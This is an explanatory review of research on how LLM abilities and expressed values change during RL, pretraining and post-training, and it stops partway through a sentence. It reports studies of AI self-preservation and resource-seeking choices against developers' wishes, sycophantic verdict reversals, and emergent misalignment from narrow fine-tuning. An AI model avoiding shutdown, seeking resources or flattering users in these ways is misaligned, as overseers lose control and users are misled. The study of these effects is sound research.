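A researcher who knows that accuracy per token will rise from 0.80 to 0.95 can calculate that the share of correct ten-token answers will rise from about 11% to 60%. This steep rise would surprise only someone who had recorded nothing but exact matches. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, steep rises can also occur because a model can't do a task that needs several separate skills until it has learned all of them.

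A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may not have been predictable in advance. The smooth curves in the mirage paper already included results from the largest models. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved before accuracy did, but they could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

Forecasts about what larger models will be able to do can be wrong, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. They recommended building a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

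## How abilities change during reinforcement learning

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the apparent jumps between model sizes. It matters more in reinforcement learning, because developers also use the score to train the model. They give the model problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or programs with automatic tests, and reward correct answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a nearly correct answer.

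### Learning from occasional successes

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive score more likely and those in attempts with a negative score less likely. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, it scores about 3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

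Suppose that a model has the same success rate $p$ on every problem. The share of problems with at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success | Problems with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% | 81% |
| 90% | 100% | 81% |
| 99% | 100% | 15% |

At a 0.1% success rate, the model learns from fewer than 2 problems in 100, while at 10% it learns from about 81. Success therefore speeds up learning, which produces more success, until the model has no problems left that it sometimes fails.

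A simple model shows how long the slow part can last. Let one adjustable number $\theta$ set the success rate through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Following the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

The success rate takes 905 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 95 to rise from 1% to 10%, and only 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. A graph of it would look flat for most of the run and then rise sharply, even though the rate grew tenfold during the flat part. Real methods rescale the rewards and learn from a limited number of attempts, which changes these times, but slow starts remain likely when success is rare.

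If the model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that this kind of training fails when the problems are too hard for the starting model. Long problems are especially difficult because one mistake can ruin the answer. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, independently, solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it solves 7.7% of such problems. Training on shorter problems can produce that improvement, which is one way easy problems can make harder ones learnable.

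*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised learner trained on tasks of several lengths. Each move to a longer task begins with a long plateau near zero reward and ends with a rapid rise. During the plateau, most rewards come from lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes in earlier steps, so the learner learns little from them. The reward rule and the mix of problems can therefore produce ordered steps on their own.

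### The "aha moment"

The best-known supposed jump during reinforcement learning came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining, with rewards for accuracy and for using a set format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) summarises their report that answers grew longer, scores rose, and at an "aha moment" the model began to reconsider what it had already written. The developers also reported that the word "wait", which often marks this behaviour, appeared abruptly.

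Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether self-reflection was new to R1-Zero. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and looked for self-reflection in its answers, using both a keyword search and another language model. The base model already reflected fairly often, with words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. So the training made an existing behaviour more common, and that behaviour is a poor measure of reasoning ability.

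The growing length of the answers is also ambiguous evidence that a model is learning to think for longer, because some of the growth is probably a side effect of GRPO's formula. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. If two wrong answers have the same negative score, each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token answer gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer.

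*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" back through pretraining and mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training. It also cites a 2026 report by Tang and colleagues that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale. That is much closer to the size of leading models than most of the evidence here. However, the report did not include how often the starting model used such phrases, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was new or only became more frequent.

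### Smooth curves of reward against compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip). They fitted the share of problems solved, $R_C$, after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

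$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. With $B=2$, about the value for the paper's preferred method, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10%.

The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 53,000 maths problems, minus 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times. The curve fitted to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65 by 100,000. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 1.0. In three repeated shorter runs, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way.

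The ceiling depends on the training method as well as on compute. In one comparison, calculating the model's output probabilities with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Several other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Model size also had a large effect. Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

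This is good evidence that average scores can follow a predictable path, but only when the training method is stable. Some of the methods Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and almost in a straight line. The smooth pretraining formula of Kaplan and colleagues similarly leaves out the start of training.

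*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the S-curve and a simpler law in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute. On average, each explained over 99% of the variation in the results used for fitting, so a close fit doesn't establish the shape of the curve. Predictions up to twice the compute, a short extrapolation, were reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning.

An average over 1,000 problems also can't rule out jumps on individual problems. If 20 problems went from never solved to always solved, the average would rise by only 0.02, which is the margin of error Khatri and colleagues use for the ceiling.

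### A jump on one kind of problem

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a much narrower skill in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen it. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any tape containing a particular sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

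When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, the model did not improve, as the GRPO formula would predict. So they first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still completely solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

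The paper compares this to grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy that small networks show on arithmetic, but the model may have been learning before the jump. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 correct programs to learn from over the 450 steps.

The jump came earlier when the researchers saved successful attempts and reused them, although the rise afterwards was slower. The model also mastered the target family after practising on simpler puzzles and then on other pattern-matching puzzles, but not when equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers replaced the pattern-matching ones. So learning related skills first can help, as with the staircase functions. But those other puzzles were not a necessary stage, because the model had also mastered the target family without practising on any others when it received partial credit first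 and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards. On a harder family, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero throughout, even with partial credit.

The smooth curve and the jump are compatible. The puzzles in this family all need roughly the same strategy, so a model that finds it can solve nearly all of them at once. A large collection of maths problems needs many strategies, which the model can find at different times, so its average score can rise smoothly. Sun and colleagues warn that averages over mixed collections hide what happens on the hardest problems.

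### From procedure to planning

Two phases may also exist within ordinary maths training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight models, some of which also process images. They divided the tokens in the models' answers into planning and execution:

1. Collect phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions.
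2. Group phrases with similar meanings, such as different ways of suggesting another approach.
3. Keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions, and count every token in those phrases as planning.
4. Count all other tokens, including calculations and formatting, as execution.

Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, and their answers became longer and more accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model first has to become reliable at procedures, because one wrong calculation makes an answer wrong, and then improves mainly by learning to plan. They interpret "aha moments" as the discovery of a new strategy.

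The pattern appeared in several model families, and removing a random 30% of the planning phrases changed the curves little. But the phases overlap, and the first was short or absent in some stronger models. Those models may have mastered the procedures in earlier training. If so, the order holds but is little help in predicting what will happen in a particular run. A wider variety of planning phrases also does not necessarily mean better planning, because longer answers have room for more of them, and GRPO can lengthen wrong answers for unrelated reasons.

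Wang and colleagues also changed the training method to give planning tokens more weight, and reported better results than with ordinary GRPO. This supports the idea that those tokens matter, but it would be better evidence for phases if the extra weight helped only late in training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A jump in success rate from 0.1% to 90% could mean that the model has learned something new or that it now does reliably what it previously did by luck. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

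Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

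Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

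Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's maths results, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. In contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

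Later studies have challenged the general conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the gains were not visible in the average. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the score with 256 attempts above the starting model's.

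The model may already have been able to solve some of those newly solved problems before reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given another 256 attempts and no further training, it would have a 23% chance of solving it. The overall rise in the second experiment is harder to explain this way, since it included every problem both before and after training.

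Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, side with Yue and colleagues, although their own results are mixed. Over 13 checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. The starting model could evidently solve most of the problems already, but the 256-attempt score would have fallen if training had narrowed the model's abilities. Their better evidence is that simple detectors using the model's internal activity did not get noticeably better at identifying reasoning mistakes as training went on.

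*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), another study of internal activity, reports that training strengthened many reasoning-related features that the starting model already had. It also found 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning at first but a clear one by the end. These features grew steadily, and some may have been present before but too weak to detect.

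The Manufactoria puzzles are the best evidence for a new ability. The starting model had never seen the programming language, and if it failed all 12,800 attempts on the test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Partial credit was essential to this result, so it doesn't show that a plain right-or-wrong reward would have been enough. In a separate experiment with simulated bouncing balls, the trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, up from almost none, but it failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both 1 and 256 attempts, but its training included guidance from a teacher, which may have supplied the new solutions.

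*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a position between the two sides, in which a model gains new abilities by making its old ones more reliable. In the 50-step example, the model could already perform every kind of step at 80% accuracy, but had only a 0.4% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts, which is for practical purposes a new ability, even though the model learned no new kind of step.

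Whether a jump in performance counts as a new ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts the starting model gets. A researcher needs to see the model fail a problem about 3,000 times in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem is below 0.1%. Most of these comparisons use fewer than a tenth as many attempts.

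## Whether values mature in stages or follow the training data

The claim that a model's values mature during training requires a standard of maturity. Researchers can agree on what counts as progress in maths because the problems have right answers. Agreement is harder for values, because someone has to decide which changes in a model's answers about stealing or immigration count as maturing. The claim that values follow the training data needs no such standard, only the prediction that different text will produce different answers.

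Researchers measure a model's values from its answers, or sometimes from its internal activity. Neither shows whether the model has motives of its own. A model can argue like a principled adult simply because it has learned how such people write.

### Moral stages in finished models

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to moral reasoning. He gave people dilemmas and scored their reasons rather than their choices. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, which he thought people go through in order, although many never reach the last ones.

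In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas, including this one, to 13 models with about 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Other AI models then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

| Stage | Main concern | A possible reason in Heinz's case | Typical share of people | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison | 5% | 0% |
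| 2 | Self-interest | He would be lonely without her | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | What others expect | A good husband would do it | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and order | Society can't work if people steal | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Rights that laws should protect | Her right to live outweighs a property right | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone should save a life, whoever's it is | 5% | 31% |

Larger models scored somewhat higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage of moral reasoning, but size group explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17, close to GPT-4o's 5.22, although small models should have been at lower stages if moral reasoning matured with scale. The averages ran from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B.

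The Qwen models are the best evidence for maturation, since their average stage rose from 5.00 at 32 billion parameters to 5.67 at 80 billion and 6.00 at 235 billion. However, the largest model was a version with extra training in reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model was already at stage 5. The results don't show any model passing through stages 1 to 4.

Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to use the language of stages 5 and 6 without the development behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Human raters tend to reward answers that mention rights and dignity, so models learn to write such answers. Some models also gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that better fitted stage 3 or 4.

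The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it did not compare models before and after post-training. Kasat and colleagues offer a programming model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control, arguing that it had less training on moral answers and lower stage scores. But its average stage score of 5.33 is higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size.

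The AI judges are another weakness, since they had similar post-training and may give high scores to the same phrases. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The divergence between the models' stages and people's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, is 0.20 to 0.76 in one caption but above 0.60 for every model in another. It is about 0.36 when calculated from the percentages in the table above. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the overall pattern.

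A more basic limit is that all 13 were finished models. Each could have gone through lower stages during pretraining, but this would be difficult to test because early checkpoints can't write coherent reasons for a judge to score.

If models' values mature, they should also converge as the models become more capable. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As the models became more capable, their answers differed more from each other and from those of a representative sample of people. The growing difference from people could mean that models are heading for a kind of maturity that few people reach, but the growing difference between models is the opposite of what a common endpoint would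 produce.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

Values could also mature by becoming more consistent, whatever their content. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes. They reported that a single scale of value could represent a model's choices, and that such a scale fit better for larger and more capable models.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit such a scale to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether the preferences carry over to new ones:

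1. Take a statement from the earlier study and identify what makes the outcome desirable.
2. Write three weaker and three stronger versions, giving a "ladder" of seven. A ladder about a forest, for example, might run from a vague promise of protection to permanent legal protection.
3. Compare every version with the same unrelated statement 20 times, and record how often the model chooses the version from the ladder.
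4. Count the ladder as coherent for that comparison if this share never falls from one version to the next.

They did this for 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, which gave 3,000 curves per model. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with and without time to reason before answering. The fit in this table measures how closely a curve that never falls can match the model's choices, where 1 is a perfect match.

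| Model | Coherent curves, no reasoning | Fit, no reasoning | Coherent curves, with reasoning | Fit, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 0.853 | 58.2% | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 0.932 | 74.3% | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 0.880 | 58.6% | 0.914 |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, and reasoning raised the smallest model's coherence more than switching to the largest model did. The models could still order the versions correctly. When the largest model directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it picked the more desirable one 99% of the time.

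The share of coherent curves is an all-or-nothing score, like the exact-match scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, because a curve passes only if all six steps are right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, would pass on only 53% of curves, and at 80% it would pass on 26%. The gap between Nano and Mini may therefore reflect a modest difference in consistency. But Mini also does better than the largest model, with or without reasoning, on the fit, which is a continuous measure.

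Another weakness of the score is that a flat curve passes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of coherent curves, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest of the 16 configurations. Its choices often did not depend on which version it saw. This can be coherent if the other statement matters much more, but it means the model passed many tests without showing any sensitivity to the changes.

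Three models from one family are too few to overturn a trend across many models. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so the models differ in more than size. Still, their results count against the idea that coherence is a stage models reach at a certain size. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, had 60.0% coherent curves, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

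Coherence also varied by subject. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of the models' curves were coherent on life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion in the training text, and that models reproduce the contradictions. This is a guess, because they had no access to most of that text.

### Moral distinctions during pretraining

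Checkpoints let researchers look for moral development within a single training run. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model trained on about 2 billion tokens every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint he trained probes, simple classifiers that try to distinguish two kinds of sentence using the model's internal activity.

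One probing task was to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A harder task used pairs in which the moral meaning depends on the context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. Another classifier, trained for comparison, used only which words each sentence contained.

| What the probe had to detect | Step at which it reached 70% accuracy | Accuracy from the words alone |
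|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative descriptions | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical errors | 6,000 | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson points out that the order in which models learn the four tasks exactly matches how easy each one is to solve from the words alone. So although the progression from simple labels to judgements in context looks like moral development, a model that learns the simplest statistics first would produce the same sequence without any special process for morality.

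The model learned more than a list of good and bad words. When the probe for context was trained on three types of sentence pair and tested on a fourth, it was right 85% of the time in the finished model, compared with 60% for the words-only classifier. The probe's accuracy on that test passed 70% by step 3,000, which puts the delay after the first moral distinction at 2,000 steps, compared with 4,000 by the other measure.

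Grammar may have come last here because the probes used an average of the model's activity over the whole sentence, which makes word order hard to detect. By contrast, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that models preferred grammatical word forms early in training, before their representations of word meanings settled. The probe results all come from one training run, so they can't show whether the order would be the same with a different random seed.

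In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations. The patterns of activity for the six overlapped only slightly, but far more than those for a matched set of non-moral concepts, and this arrangement formed early in pretraining. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will cluster separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. He found no sign of these two clusters and concluded that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text. However, six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have given a statistically significant result even if the clusters were there.

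Models can distinguish between moral foundations without post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five foundations were already separable in all seven base models it examined, which had only been pretrained.

The probes measure moral knowledge, though, and a model can tell betrayal from a greeting without objecting to betrayal. It needs that distinction to predict what villains say as well as what heroes say, so a model with that knowledge could express almost any values.

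### When models start to give way

A study of moral verdicts comes closer to measuring expressed values, although it tests how firmly a model holds a verdict rather than which verdict it prefers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model series for sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to please a user who has given no new evidence.

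In each trial, the model read a short account of something a person had done, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers supplied the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A simulated user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The score is the probability that the model reversed the verdict after disagreement, minus the probability that it did so after a neutral remark.

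The behaviour appeared at different points in different series:

- In OLMo-3 7B, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers added text containing instructions and replies late in pretraining.
- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52.
- In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the developers trained the model on demonstrations.

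The differences between the models count against a built-in timetable. They don't rule out a fixed order of skills behind the behaviour, because Piaget would have allowed the timing to vary. Huang and Cai attribute the differences to the data, which fits the jump in OLMo-3 well. Apertus fits less well, because its score did not rise even though its pretraining text also included some instruction-style material. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data.

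### Changing what the text says about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of pretraining text about AI by comparing four models with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

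The test questions described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered two actions. One action followed the developers' wishes and the other served the AI's own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles, but not those in a second set, drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

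| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model with no preference between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so a score of 51% doesn't show a consistent preference for misbehaving.

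Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. So identical post-training did not erase the effect of the different pretraining data.

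The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI had the worst score before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. One explanation that Tice and colleagues consider is that later training can more easily target and suppress a behaviour the model has seen often. Other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misalignment, so developers can't rely on bad examples to improve a model. But a developer who tested these models at the end of pretraining would have ranked two of them in the wrong order, so an early check of a model's values may fail to predict the result even when later training is identical.

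Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. If a model's values had to form during an early critical period, late examples should have helped much less.

These results are good evidence that pretraining text can change expressed values. However, the error bars cover different wordings of the questions rather than repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results depend on the random seed. Choosing option A in a test is also a prediction of what an AI assistant would do, and the same model may behave differently when it can act.

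### Learning a stance from demonstrations

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations and often continues with preference training, which teaches the model to favour some answers over others. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through both phases. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic.

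Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. They used two measures for a training phase that runs from $t$ to $t'$:

$$\text{drift magnitude}=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s),\qquad \text{drift time}=\frac{\text{steps until } v(s) \text{ is close to its peak or low point}}{\text{total steps in the phase}}$$

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the most extreme value.

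Researchers trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains artificial tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of the phase. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

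The same starting model thus ended up with different stances, each resembling the dataset it was trained on. Most developers use such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions and probably don't intend to teach it a position on immigration. The model was matching a new source of text, though the speed of the change might make it look like a new stage.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training with two standard datasets changed the stances much less, but their figures are more mixed. One method, SimPO, raised support by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change, which is more than the change they report from Alpaca. The largest shift on abortion under any of the three methods was 0.13.

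They explain the generally small changes by the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took the same stance and differed in style or length. The formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, shows why this matters:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the preferred answer and $y_-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this phase. $\beta$ is a setting, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers support immigration but only the preferred one is polite, the model can reduce the loss by becoming more polite but not by changing sides.

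To test this, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. A third method, PPO, hardly changed support because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. In this experiment, a large shift required answers that differed in values, but the training method determined how much of that difference the model learned.

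### When earlier opinions persist

Two developers can therefore give a model the same opinions in the last phase and get different results, depending on what came before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured this with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 datasets, in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model sides with each group, its agreement with the first group is

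$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

After training, the models favoured the majority in their training data more strongly than the data itself did. Liu and colleagues also found this exaggeration in the models' full probabilities, so it doesn't come only from always giving the likeliest answer, which could turn a 70% majority into 100% agreement. The preference carried over more weakly to questions that the training data did not cover.

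They then tried to undo the preferences of 11 versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99:

- A second round of SFT largely erased the starting preference. Every version reached equal agreement when the new data contained 40% to 60% Democratic answers.
- DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. The most extreme ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.
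- Some sequences that included GRPO could not bring certain models back to equal agreement with any of the mixtures.

This may be the same limit as in maths training, where GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt earns the same reward.

A model's final score can also leave out part of its history. Among models that sided with Republicans at the end of a two-phase sequence, an attempt to override that preference changed 10% of answers from those that had been neutral after the first phase and 2% from those that had sided with Republicans from the start. Liu and colleagues counted every model with less than 0.4 agreement with Democrats as Republican, so the second group may simply have had stronger preferences by the end.

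Huang and Cai found that the post-training route had a similar influence on sycophancy. They tried to predict which questions a finished model would give way on under pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure could predict. They did this for six models that had related versions from the same base. When users stated an opposing opinion, using the model's own checkpoint after DPO removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error. Using a version from a different post-training route removed at most 44%, and using the base model removed at most 15%. Models from the same base can therefore have similar average scores but give way on different questions.

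In ordinary models, it is hard to tell which training phase a political stance came from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that, on each policy issue, all the pretraining and post-training datasets it examined leaned in the same direction. The stance in one SFT dataset was significantly stronger than in the pretraining text on five of eight issues. A model trained on such data could have picked up its stance in either phase or both, so experiments that change one dataset at a time are more informative.

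### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while similar control models did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The data caused the change, but someone who knew only that the data consisted of programs would not have expected the model's advice about everyday life to change.

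One proposed explanation relies on what the model learned earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues that linked the effect to internal features resembling a "toxic persona". If pretraining has taught a model to imitate many kinds of character, a small amount of harmful text may make it favour one that is harmful in general. On this account, the effect of the narrow data depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the data itself.

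Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the change can also be sudden. They froze a model's parameters and trained only a small addition, called an adapter, made up of two vectors (lists of numbers). During training, the direction in which the vectors were moving changed sharply, and the model went from aligned to misaligned behaviour around the same time. They interpreted this as a phase transition.

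Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a dataset of risky financial advice. To detect a turn at step $t$, they compared the adapter's vector $v_t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

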